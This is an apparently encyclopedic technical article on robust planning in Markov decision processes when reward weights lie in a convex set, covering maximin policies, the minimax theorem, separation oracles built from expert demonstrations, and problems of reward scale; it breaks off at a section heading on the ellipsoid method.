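# Robust planning under convex reward uncertainty with separation oracles, the ellipsoid method and follow-the-perturbed-leader

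## The planning problem when rewards are known only up to a convex set

Robust planning under reward uncertainty means choosing how to act when an agent can predict the consequences of its actions but has only partial information about their value. A delivery robot may have an exact map and an exact model of its own wheels, but only a rough estimate of how much worse it is to cross a flower bed than to arrive two minutes late. The robust approach considers the set of all reward functions that fit the available information and looks for the behaviour whose worst result over that set is as good as possible. It combines models from operations research with algorithms from optimisation theory. It is relevant to AI safety because a designer who writes a reward function by hand for reinforcement learning can easily leave something out. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies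 with expert guidance*, studied the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights lie somewhere in a convex set. They showed that an algorithm for planning with a single known reward is enough to solve the problem for the whole set, provided one can also test whether a given reward belongs to it.

### Policies, returns and feature totals

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with finitely many states and actions. An agent that takes action a in state s moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), regardless of its earlier path. The distribution p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. A reward that arrives t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

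A policy is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. A history-dependent policy takes account of all the states and actions so far.

The reward is the part the agent does not fully know. Huang and colleagues describe each state s by a vector φ(s) of k features, each between 0 and 1, such as how much of a tile is grass. The reward in s is w·φ(s): multiply each feature by its weight and add up. The agent knows φ but not the weights w. A policy's return is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and because expectation is linear, the weights come out in front:

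E[Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ

The vector μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. Two policies with the same μ earn the same return under every possible w. So the search for a policy can become a search for a good μ, which has only k coordinates.

Feature totals are themselves a summary of something finer, the state-action frequencies. Let d(s,a) be the sum over t of γ^t times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. Then μ is the sum of d(s,a)φ(s) over all pairs. The frequencies of any policy obey a conservation law. For every state s′,

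Σ_a d(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in s′, and the right side is the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow in from other states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also gives the way back: every non-negative d that satisfies these equations belongs to some stationary policy, which one recovers by dividing, π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_b d(s,b). (In a state the agent never reaches the denominator is zero, and any action will do.)

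### The maximin problem

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A polytope is a bounded convex set with flat sides. We can describe it either by finitely many linear inequalities or by a list of its corners, since every point in it is a weighted average of the corners.

The state-action frequencies form a polytope because the conservation law and the condition d ≥ 0 are linear. Its corners are the frequencies of deterministic stationary policies. Feature totals depend linearly on frequencies, so the achievable set P_F, the set of all μ that some policy attains, is also a polytope. Since P_F is convex, it contains the average of any two policies' feature totals, which an agent can attain by tossing a coin before its first step to choose which policy to follow to the end.

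The reward set P_R contains the reward weights that the agent considers possible. It may come from explicit inequalities or from the behaviour of an expert. All that matters for now is that it is convex, closed and bounded. The planning problem is

max over μ in P_F of min over w in P_R of w·μ

The inner minimum is the return a policy guarantees as long as the true weights lie in P_R. A maximin policy maximizes this guarantee.

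Requiring P_R to be convex is not very restrictive. If the designer has only a finite list of candidate rewards, adding all their weighted averages turns the list into a polytope without changing any policy's guarantee, because a linear function on a polytope always takes its lowest value at a corner.

### Two routes, two rewards

A robot can take route A or route B. Route A earns 100 under reward 1 and 60 under reward 2, while route B earns 70 and 90. Let reward 1 be w = (1,0) and reward 2 be w = (0,1), so the feature totals are (100,60) for A and (70,90) for B. (Totals this large require a discount factor above 0.99.) The reward set is the segment of all blends (q, 1−q) with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1.

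| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Always B | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Route B is the better of the two single routes, with a guarantee of 70, but randomising between them does better. If the robot takes A with probability p, its expected return is 70 + 30p under reward 1 and 90 − 30p under reward 2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1/3 and gives 80.

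No policy can guarantee more than 80, because the reward set includes the blend w = (1/2, 1/2). Under this blend, A earns (100 + 60)/2 = 80 and B earns (70 + 90)/2 = 80, so every mixture of the routes also earns 80. An adversary choosing the reward to hurt the robot would pick this blend, because under a general blend w = (q, 1 − q), A earns 60 + 40q and B earns 90 − 20q, and the larger of the two is lowest at q = 1/2.

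Randomisation does not always help. In Huang and colleagues' own example, the top route earns 100 and 70 under two rewards, and the bottom route earns 90 under both. Putting any weight on the top route lowers the return under the second reward below 90, so the maximin policy takes only the bottom route.

### A zero-sum game and its minimax theorem

One can view the maximin problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks μ in P_F, an adversary picks w in P_R, and the agent receives w·μ. The adversary need not represent a real opponent, since its role is to help compute the reward the agent can guarantee for every w in P_R.

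*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) models planning against a real adversary as a game. A robot has to cross a mapped building while the adversary places sensors that the robot cannot detect, and each placement produces a different cost vector. The robot's pure strategies are the deterministic policies, and the adversary's are the individual cost vectors. The best plan for the robot turned out to be a probability distribution over several paths, and the best plan for the adversary a distribution over sensor placements.

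One can solve small problems by writing down the whole payoff matrix, but for larger problems the matrix is too big. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 4^100 deterministic policies, about 10^60. Huang and colleagues point out that the corners of P_R, which are the adversary's pure strategies, can also be exponentially numerous. A practical method therefore has to work with both sets without listing them.

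The minimax theorem tells us what such a method can aim for. One half of it is easy and holds for any game. If the adversary moves second, it can tailor w to the agent's choice. If the agent moves second, it has that advantage instead. Hence

max over μ of min over w of w·μ ≤ min over w of max over μ of w·μ

The theorem states that the two sides are equal when the payoff is linear in each argument separately (bilinear) and both sets are convex, closed and bounded. In that case, moving second gives no advantage. John von Neumann proved the original version in 1928 for probability distributions over finitely many strategies.

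The minimax theorem can fail when the maximiser's set of choices is not convex. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, gives a counterexample with payoff xy, where the maximiser may choose only −1 or 1 and the minimiser any number between them. The maximiser gets −1 if it moves first and 0 if it moves second. The order of moves also matters for the two routes if the robot may not randomise, since it can guarantee 70 if it moves first and 80 if the adversary does. Allowing mixtures of A and B makes the robot's set of choices convex and raises its guarantee when moving first to 80.

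There is a proof that also hints at an algorithm. Hazan (2006), in *Approximate Convex Optimization by Online Game Playing*, derives the theorem from the existence of low-regret algorithms, extending an argument by Freund and Schapire. Regret is the gap between what a sequence of decisions earned and what the best fixed decision would have earned. On convex sets there are algorithms whose average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. For the planning game the argument goes like this:

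1. Let the agent choose μ₁, …, μ_T with such an algorithm, and let the adversary answer each μ_t with the weights w_t that are worst for it.
2. The payoff in round t is then exactly what μ_t guarantees, so it cannot exceed the maximin value. Neither can the average payoff.
3. Low regret means that the average payoff is almost as high as the best fixed μ would have earned against w₁, …, w_T. By linearity, this is what the best μ earns against the average weight vector, which lies in P_R because P_R is convex. So it is at least the minimax value.
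4. The maximin value is therefore at least the minimax value minus the average regret. Let T grow, and the regret term vanishes.

The first step uses the convexity of the agent's strategy set. If a robot could choose only pure routes and the adversary moved second, the robot would earn at most 70 per round, while some fixed route would have earned at least 80, so its regret would never fall below 10 per round.

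Calder's proof that a saddle point exists uses no algorithm. It assigns each candidate pair (μ, w) the integral of max(0, w·μ′ − w′·μ)² over all alternatives μ′ and w′. This integral is zero exactly when (μ, w) is a saddle point, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Since the integral is continuous in (μ, w) and the sets are compact, some pair minimises it. Because the sets are convex, a small step from that pair towards any other stays inside them, and comparing first-order changes shows that the minimum is zero. Calder assumes that both sets have an interior, which the two segments in the example lack in the plane. They satisfy the assumption when each is described by its own coordinate, p or q.

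In the example, the saddle point is μ = (80,80) with w = (1/2,1/2). A saddle point is useful in practice because its weights can be used to verify that the policy is optimal. Here, running an ordinary planner on the reward (1/2,1/2) shows that no policy scores above 80 on that reward, so no policy can guarantee more than 80.

### Stationary policies, starting states and observed rewards

Grand-Clément proves that an agent facing an unknown reward gains nothing from memory if it sees only states and actions. The state-action frequencies of any history-dependent policy satisfy the conservation law, so some stationary policy has the same frequencies, and hence the same return under every reward in the set. The argument does not use the convexity of P_R.

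The agent may need to randomise, and it can do so in two equivalent ways. It can draw a deterministic policy at the start and keep to it, or it can follow one stationary policy that randomises in each state. McMahan and colleagues use this equivalence to convert between mixed strategies and stochastic policies. To turn a mixture into a stationary policy, one must average the state-action frequencies of the deterministic policies and then divide by the total frequency of each state. Averaging the action probabilities directly gives the wrong answer when one policy visits a state much more often than another.

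An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal for every probability distribution over starting states at once. With an uncertain reward there may be no such policy, and the best one can depend on how likely each start is. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and γ = 0, so that only the first reward counts. An unknown number t between 0 and 1 sets the rewards in both states:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
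|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 − t | −1 |
| s₁ | 0 | 2t − 1 |

An agent that starts in s₁ should always take action 1, since action 2 could lose it 1 if t = 0. Now let the agent start in either state with equal probability. In s₀ it should take action 1. If it takes action 1 in s₁ with probability y, its guarantee is ½·min(y, 1−y), which is highest at y = 1/2. Always taking action 1 in s₁ now guarantees 0, while the even mixture guarantees 1/4. The mixture does better because t is the same number in both states, so a low t that makes action 2 bad in s₁ also gives the agent a high reward in s₀. Finding the best worst-case action in each state separately therefore does not, in general, give a maximin policy.

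An agent that observes its rewards can guarantee a higher return than one that doesn't. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step and the other nothing, but the agent doesn't know which. Without feedback, the best policy is to toss a fair coin between them at every step, which guarantees an expected discounted return of ½/(1−γ), or 5 when γ = 0.9. An agent that sees its rewards can toss the coin once, learn which action is rewarded, and take that action from then on. Its expected return is ½ + γ/(1−γ), or 9.5 for the same γ.

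This gain depends on the reward set having just two members. A convex set containing both also contains their average, under which both actions give a reward of ½ at every step. Feedback then carries no information, and the guarantee falls back to 5. Grand-Clément extends this point to every convex compact reward set. Observing rewards doesn't help an agent that already knows the reward function, so agents with and without feedback face the same minimax value. By the minimax theorem, a stationary policy attains that value. This result covers only the worst case, so an agent that learns from feedback may still do better than one without it if the true reward is more favorable.

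The example also distinguishes an adversary that draws one of two rewards at random from one that imposes their average. The agent's expected return is the same in both cases if it observes no rewards. If it does observe them, it can learn about which one was drawn, whereas the average leaves it nothing to learn. McMahan and colleagues let the adversary randomize over a finite list of cost vectors, so they must assume that the agent cannot see its costs. Otherwise, the active cost vector would be a hidden state that the agent could learn about from each cost, and the problem would become a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve.

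### Why uncertain transitions are harder

Most research on robust MDPs concerns uncertain transition probabilities, and much of it assumes rectangularity, which reward uncertainty does not require. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) distinguishes two forms. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of the other states. It is (s,a)-rectangular if the choice is independent for each state and action. A single unknown parameter that affects two states, such as a friction coefficient that holds for the whole floor, violates both forms.

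Rewards rarely satisfy such a condition, since a weight on grass, for example, sets the reward on every grassy tile. Finding the worst reward for a fixed policy is still a convex problem, even when the constraints on w link many states. The policy fixes μ, so the problem is to minimise the linear function w·μ over a convex set.

Imposing rectangularity on rewards would also make the answer worse. Suppose routes A and B share no state with nonzero reward. If the adversary can choose the reward in each state separately, it can apply reward 2 along A and reward 1 along B at the same time. Route A then earns at most 60, route B at most 70, and no mixture guarantees more than 70. The robot loses the 10 points it gained from knowing that one reward function applies everywhere. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, state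 that the only motive for rectangularity is computational. They studied coupled reward uncertainty with known transitions, and in their experiments coupled sets produced less conservative policies than rectangular ones.

Unlike rewards, transition probabilities affect the return nonlinearly. The probability of a path is the product of the transition probabilities along it, and the return of a stationary policy involves the inverse of a matrix that contains all the transition probabilities. These probabilities also appear in the conservation law, so an adversary that changes them changes the achievable set.

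Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in an earlier paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard for general convex sets of transitions. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Grand-Clément presents a later, shorter proof in which the states are the n vertices of a directed graph. The agent has only one action, so it has nothing to decide. The reward is 1 in state s₀ and 0 in the others. The uncertainty set is the convex polytope of all transition matrices that use only edges of the graph and whose columns, like their rows, add up to 1.

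The adversary tries to make visits to s₀ rare. The condition on the columns makes the long-run distribution uniform over the states that the agent keeps visiting, so the average time between visits to s₀ is at most n steps. By Jensen's inequality, the return is therefore at least 1/(1−γ^n). The adversary reaches this bound only if the agent returns to s₀ after exactly n steps every time, which requires the graph to have a Hamiltonian cycle, one that passes through every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case return is NP-hard too. The set is convex, which was enough when the rewards were uncertain, but here the column sums link the transitions out of different states and make the problem hard.

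Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately in each state, so its task becomes an MDP and dynamic programming works again. However, the uncertainty set is larger. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball of transition models with the smallest rectangular set around it, and find that the ball's share of the volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Most of the rectangular set lies near corners where the transitions are unfavorable in every state at once. They also show that the hardness proof does not cover such balls, so planning may still be tractable for some coupled sets. Even for rectangular sets, Pérez shows that a polynomial-time test of whether some policy guarantees a given return would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is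 a long-standing open question.

Planning remains hard even with only a few candidate transition models. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy against just two is already NP-hard. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard when the set of transition models is finite. They also correct earlier claims that local search over policies always succeeds. In their counterexample, which has three states and two transition models, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and every small change makes it worse, although another policy costs only 0.1. A search that starts at the bad policy and takes small steps stays close to it. They show that local search cannot get stuck this way when only the costs are uncertain, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state.

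Planning with coupled rewards can become NP-hard when the transitions are also uncertain. Kitamura and colleagues show this for a finite set of coupled costs combined with a finite (s,a)-rectangular set of transitions, the most restrictive form of rectangularity. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for convex s-rectangular polytopes of reward and transition pairs, in which the reward may depend on the next state. Even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in that setting.

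## Building the reward set and testing whether a reward belongs to it

An algorithm needs access to the reward set P_R to find the worst reward for a policy. Writing the set out in full is often impossible because a single expert demonstration can impose one inequality for every policy. Huang and colleagues therefore require only a procedure that tests one weight vector at a time.

### Separation oracles

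A separation oracle for a closed convex set P takes a point x and returns "yes" if x lies in P. Otherwise, it returns a vector a and a number b such that a·y ≤ b for every y in P, but a·x > b. The equation a·y = b describes a hyperplane, a flat boundary with all of P on one side and x on the other.

Such a hyperplane exists for every x outside P. Let x* be the point of P nearest to x. The hyperplane through x* perpendicular to the line from x* to x separates x from P, because no point of P lies on x's side of it. If one did, the segment from x* to that point would lie in P by convexity, and the points on the segment close to x* would be nearer to x than x* is.

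A "no" answer with a hyperplane rules out every point on x's side, not just x. The ellipsoid method uses these cuts to optimise over the set without needing a full description of it.

For simple sets the oracle is trivial. The oracle for the box [−1,1]^k checks each coordinate of the point, and if the third is 1.4, it returns the inequality w₃ ≤ 1. An oracle for the intersection of several sets queries each set's oracle in turn and stops at the first "no", returning that oracle's hyperplane. This hyperplane also separates the point from the intersection, because the intersection lies inside each of the sets.

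### Inequalities, comparisons and lists of scenarios

The simplest reward set is defined by linear inequalities c·w ≥ b that the agent knows. The oracle checks them one by one and returns any that fails. Such an inequality may come from observing that a policy with feature totals μ has a total reward of at least 5, which gives μ·w ≥ 5. Huang and colleagues note that if the observation comes from a sample of trajectories, standard concentration bounds ensure that the inequality holds with high probability.

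In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) represent many kinds of human feedback as the set of rewards that the feedback leaves possible. If a person prefers the second of two trajectories, the first can't have the higher return, which gives one linear inequality on the reward weights. A preference between two policies also gives a linear inequality. The common Bradley–Terry model says that a person prefers trajectory 1 with probability q = e^{G₁}/(e^{G₁} + e^{G₂}), where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. This implies G₁ − G₂ = log(q/(1−q)), so if q is known, the weights satisfy a linear equation. Lazzati and Metelli combine different kinds of feedback by intersecting their sets.

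Some useful knowledge about the reward doesn't give a convex set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) narrows down the possible rewards by assuming that the reward rarely changes over time, or that it depends on only a few features. The average of a reward that depends only on grass and one that depends only on gravel depends on both, so the rewards with just one active feature don't form a convex set. For the few-features assumption, the paper uses a convex relaxation.

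A designer may also supply a finite list of candidate weight vectors w₁, …, w_m, in which case P_R consists of all their weighted averages. The oracle tests a vector w′ by solving a small linear program for non-negative numbers λ₁, …, λ_m that add up to 1 and satisfy λ₁w₁ + … + λ_m w_m = w′. If no such numbers exist, linear programming duality gives a separating hyperplane. Comparing the m candidates is enough to find the worst reward for a given policy.

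This shortcut relies on the return being linear in the weights. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) also starts from a finite list of candidate rewards, but it aims to match the whole distribution of an expert's returns under the worst candidate. Its policies must track the reward collected so far under every candidate, whereas a stationary policy is enough for expected return.

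### An expert who is nearly optimal

People often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write down inequalities about it. Suppose an expert follows a policy with feature totals μ_E, and the designer trusts that its return is within ε of the best possible under the true weights. Huang and colleagues define P_R as the set of all w that satisfy

μ_E·w ≥ μ·w − ε for every μ in P_F

where P_F is the achievable set of the environment in which the expert acts. Each μ contributes one linear inequality in w, so the set is convex. The corners of P_F are enough, but that still leaves one inequality per deterministic policy, or about 10^60 in the earlier example with 100 states.

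The oracle in Huang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 never lists them. Given a query w′, it works as follows:

1. Run the planner in the expert's environment with the reward w′·φ(s). The planner returns an optimal policy for w′ and its feature totals μ′.
2. Compare the optimal return μ′·w′ with the expert's return μ_E·w′.
3. If μ′·w′ > μ_E·w′ + ε, answer "no" and return the inequality (μ_E − μ′)·w + ε ≥ 0.
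4. Otherwise answer "yes".

A "yes" is correct because no policy earns more than μ′·w′ under w′, so if the expert comes within ε of that amount, it comes within ε of what every policy earns. A "no" is correct because w′ violates the inequality in step 3, which is one of those that define P_R and therefore holds for every member of P_R. The planner finds the inequality that w′ violates most, so one planner call and a few multiplications replace the search through 10^60 inequalities.

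In the earlier two-route example, route A has feature totals (100,60), route B has (70,90), and the rewards are w = (q, 1−q). An expert drives route A, and the designer sets ε = 25. On the query (0,1), the planner picks B, which earns 90, while the expert earns 60. The gap of 30 exceeds ε, so the oracle answers "no" and returns the constraint 30w₁ − 30w₂ + 25 ≥ 0. For w = (q, 1−q), this means q ≥ 1/12. On the query (0.2, 0.8), B earns 86 and A earns 68. This gap of 18 is within ε, so the oracle answers "yes".

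The tolerance ε determines how much the robot learns from the expert. With ε = 25, always taking A guarantees only about 63, since the adversary can still choose q = 1/12. With ε = 0, the demonstration implies q ≥ 1/2, so always taking A guarantees 80 and the robot no longer needs to randomise to reach that value. A small ε is risky because, if the expert is further from optimal than ε, the true weights fall outside P_R and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

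The set also needs slack for measurement error, because μ_E is usually estimated from sampled trajectories. If each of the k entries of μ_E is off by at most δ and all weights lie between −1 and 1, the estimated return is off by at most kδ, so adding kδ to ε keeps the true weights in the set.

Huang and colleagues also mention a relative version, in which the expert earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal return. Its constraints μ_E·w ≥ (1−ε)μ·w are also linear, and a similar oracle works. They assume a positive return, and the definition fails without this assumption. If the best possible return is −10 and ε = 0.1, the expert would have to earn at least −9, which is impossible.

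### Several experts in different environments

The experts may act in different environments, as long as the features mean the same thing and the true weights are the same in all of them. Expert i has its own MDP, feature totals and tolerance ε_i. P_R is the intersection of the experts' individual sets, and its oracle queries their oracles in turn, so with n experts a query takes at most n planner calls. Each call solves one expert's MDP, which may be much smaller than the agent's. In Huang and colleagues' gridworld, the expert acts on a 10×10 map and the agent on a 50×50 map.

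A second expert in the same environment can help even if it is worse than the first. Suppose one expert drives route A optimally. Then A is at least as good as route B, which gives q ≥ 1/2. If another expert drives B and is within 10 of optimal, A is better by at most 10, which gives q ≤ 2/3. Had the second expert also driven A, it would have added nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that extra experts sometimes leave the set of possible rewards unchanged, but it also gives an example where the optimal and sub-optimal experts behave completely differently in one state and the extra expert is informative.

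Demonstrations in a new environment can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations from new experts in an old one. If mud and steep slopes occur only together in the demonstration environment, with both features equal to 1, the constraints depend only on the sum of the two weights. The adversary can then put the whole penalty on either mud or slope, whichever is worse for the agent. Demonstrations in an environment where mud and slopes occur separately can constrain each weight individually.

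Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose such environments. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Their experts share the weights of a linear reward and act with a known amount of randomness. Demonstrations in a single environment can leave some directions in weight space undetermined, however many trajectories the learner collects. Earlier work had shown that as few as two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues first query the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly choose the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information where the current estimate is weakest. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn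 an equally transferable reward. Directions that cannot be determined from any of the available environments remain unknown, and errors along them can still hurt the policy in a new environment.

Villin and colleagues estimate a single reward, but their analysis also gives an ellipsoid that contains the identifiable part of the true weights with high probability. Because the ellipsoid is convex, a maximin planner could in principle use an estimate of it as part of its reward set.

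### Features the expert never met

Suppose feature j is 0 in every state of the expert's environment. Then entry j is 0 in μ_E and in every μ in that environment's achievable set, so the weight w_j drops out of every constraint except the box [−1,1]^k, in which Huang and colleagues assume all weights lie. If μ_j is positive in the agent's new environment, the adversary sets w_j = −1 to minimise w·μ. The agent thus plans as if every step on the new feature gave a reward of −1, which is why the maximin policy tends to avoid unfamiliar terrain.

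A state with new reward features can only be as bad as the box allows, not "arbitrarily bad" as one reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues wrote. The box therefore determines how far the agent will go to avoid such a state. If the lowest weight is −1 and each tile of ordinary grass has a reward of −0.1, the agent will cross up to ten tiles of grass to avoid one unfamiliar tile, ignoring discounting. If the lowest weight is −10, it will cross up to a hundred. Lazzati and Metelli's framework for reward learning instead keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so the lowest reward an unfamiliar state can have is 0.

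The adversary treats a feature that the expert could have used but avoided the same way as one the expert never encountered. Suppose the expert can reach its goal over two tiles of gravel or five tiles of grass, and the agent knows that grass has weight −0.1. Let ε = 0.1 and ignore discounting again. If the expert takes the gravel, the constraint is 2w_gravel ≥ −0.5 − 0.1, so w_gravel ≥ −0.3. If it takes the grass, the constraint is −0.5 ≥ 2w_gravel − 0.1, so w_gravel ≤ −0.2. This is only an upper limit, so the adversary can still set the weight to −1. A maximin agent becomes more willing to use a feature only when it has evidence that the feature isn't too bad, such as an expert using it when an alternative was available.

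All of this assumes that φ has an entry for the new thing. If the designer's features describe a flower bed as grass, the agent will treat it as grass.

### The scale of the reward

An expert's choices show which policies are better than others, but not in what units to measure the difference. In an introduction to IRL, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so the zero reward always fits the demonstrations. The zero reward also satisfies the expert constraints, because at w = 0 they reduce to 0 ≥ −ε.

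Sufficiently small weights also satisfy every expert constraint, whatever the expert did. Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the returns of two policies under w differ by at most (|w₁| + … + |w_k|)/(1−γ). This bound is at most ε when the absolute weights add up to at most ε(1−γ), which is 0.025 for γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.5.

Apart from the box, the constraints don't change when w and ε are multiplied by the same positive number, so doubling ε scales the reward set by a factor of two. A tolerance of 0.5 is therefore strict for a task worth 10 but useless for one worth 0.1.

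This means that in maximin planning the adversary can always choose w = 0, under which every policy earns 0, so the maximin value can't be positive. If the agent can avoid all features, for example by switching itself off at the start, a policy that does so earns 0 under every reward and is therefore a maximin policy. The objective can also fail to rank policies. In the two-route example, the weights add up to 1, which fixes their scale. If they could be any numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy the expert's constraint, the adversary would pick (0,0), and both routes and all their mixtures would guarantee 0.

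The box [−1,1]^k can make the problem worse by making every policy a maximin policy. Suppose the process never ends and each state has exactly one terrain type, with one feature per type and no other rewards. If every weight is −1, all policies earn −1/(1−γ), which is −20 when γ = 0.95. The expert is then as good as any other policy, so this weight vector belongs to P_R. No weights in the box can give any policy a lower return, so every policy has the same guarantee. The cause here is an unknown constant added to all the rewards.

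Huang and colleagues say that restricting the weights to [−1,1]^k loses no generality. This is right for a bounded reward set, because dividing all the weights and ε by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But the restriction doesn't solve the scale problem, which comes from weights that are too small, because it only limits how large they can be.

### Ways to fix the scale

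The most natural remedy is to include a part of the reward that the designer already knows. Let the reward be R₀(s) + w·φ(s), where R₀ is known, for instance a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The oracle works as before, except that the planner and the comparison both include R₀. Now w = 0 belongs to P_R only if the expert is within ε of optimal for R₀ alone. Suppose the expert could reach the goal in 10 steps but takes a 12-step detour. With γ = 0.95, the delay lowers its discounted reward by 10·(0.95^10 − 0.95^12), about 0.58. If ε = 0.5, this detour rules out w = 0, because something on the direct path must have been worth avoiding.

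In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) model a person who brings the same unknown reward θ, such as a concern for pedestrians, to every task. Each task adds a known reward R. They limit θ to values between −1 and 1. They prove that two versions of θ lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant, so they fix θ at 0 in one reference state to remove this ambiguity.

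If the agent may choose the tasks, it can measure θ by binary search. Each task has a reference state where all rewards are 0. In every other state, one action stays put and the other leads to the reference state. The expert stays in state s only if θ(s) + R(s) ≥ 0, so each demonstration shows whether θ(s) lies above or below −R(s). By adjusting R(s) after each demonstration, the agent can halve the interval containing θ(s) for all states at once. Seven demonstrations are enough to find every θ(s) to within 0.01.

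Huang and colleagues' gridworld has a goal reward of 10, terrain rewards between −0.5 and 0, and a tolerance of 0.5. They don't say whether the goal's weight is one of the unknowns in P_R, but their choice of maps suggests that it isn't. They use only maps on which a standard planning algorithm can reach the goal under every reward in P_R. If the goal's weight were unknown, P_R would include a reward that is slightly negative at the goal and zero elsewhere. The optimal policy for that reward avoids the goal, so no map would meet this condition.

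They also don't state the lower limit for the weight of the terrain that the expert never saw. A goal reward of 10 doesn't fit in [−1,1]. Dividing all rewards by 10 would make it fit, but a weight of −1 in the box would then correspond to −10 on the original scale. For the comparison policy, they draw this terrain's weight from [−1,0], so −1 may also have been the limit for the maximin policy.

If no part of the reward is known, the designer can normalise the weights with a linear condition that keeps P_R convex and excludes w = 0. The condition can fix the weight of a reference feature at a nonzero value, require the weights to add up to 1, or require some reference policy to earn at least a given positive amount. Requiring w to have length 1 would break convexity, because the average of two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. Requiring length at most 1 would keep the set convex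 but allow w = 0.

IRL methods also control the scale of rewards, but they do so to stop rewards from growing too large. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell's original method looks for a reward that maximizes how much better the expert's actions are than the alternatives. Larger rewards increase this difference, so the method needs an upper limit on the reward. A maximin planner's adversary may instead prefer rewards close to zero, which an upper limit doesn't prevent.

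The expert's mistakes can also reveal the scale of the reward if they follow a known pattern. Suppose an expert in a single state chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to e^{r₁} and e^{r₂}. If it takes the first action two thirds of the time, then r₁ − r₂ = log 2. A zero reward would have made it choose each action half the time, so the demonstrations rule out a zero reward. This inference is only as reliable as the assumed noise model, whereas the ε-expert set doesn't require one.

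Fixing the scale has two side effects. In their analysis of inexact planners, Huang and colleagues shrink slightly invalid weights towards zero until they lie in P_R. If the goal reward is fixed or the weights must add up to 1, the shrunken vector is no longer in the set, so their proof doesn't carry over as it stands. The set can also be empty, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines reward-robust planning only for non-empty, convex and compact sets. Suppose an expert in the two-route example takes a third route that earns 50 under both rewards. Under every blend, this route falls at least 30 short of the best route, so with ε = 25 no blend belongs to the set. The designer then knows that the tolerance or the features are wrong. If w = 0 were allowed, the set would never be empty and the mistake could go unnoticed.

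### Why the set must also be bounded

A reward set without upper limits also causes problems, most clearly when the agent minimises its worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return under a reward and the chosen policy's return. It is zero at w = 0 and grows in proportion to w, so the adversary prefers large rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give an example in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret. An expert demonstrates an action a₁ in one environment, and the agent has to act in another, where a₁ keeps it in its starting state and another action makes it leave permanently. One reward that fits the demonstration is zero in the starting state and K everywhere else. Under this reward, always choosing a₁ has a regret of γK/(1−γ). Another reward that fits gives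 K for choosing a₁, and under it any policy that doesn't always choose a₁ has a regret proportional to K. K can be arbitrarily large, so worst-case regret is infinite for every policy and can't distinguish between them.

Similarly, if nothing limits the weight of an unseen feature, any policy with some chance of encountering that feature has a worst-case return of minus infinity.

Limiting every reward to [−1,1] solves this, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that it is unclear what bias this box introduces compared with other bounded sets. They do show that the box favors some policies over others. In an example with two states, two actions in each and γ close to 1, one of the four deterministic policies is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards in the box. These shares of the box's volume matter for methods that average over rewards. A worst-case planner depends instead on the box's limits,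 which determine how low the reward can be where the demonstrations leave it undetermined.

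## How the ellipsoid method optimises with a separation oracle

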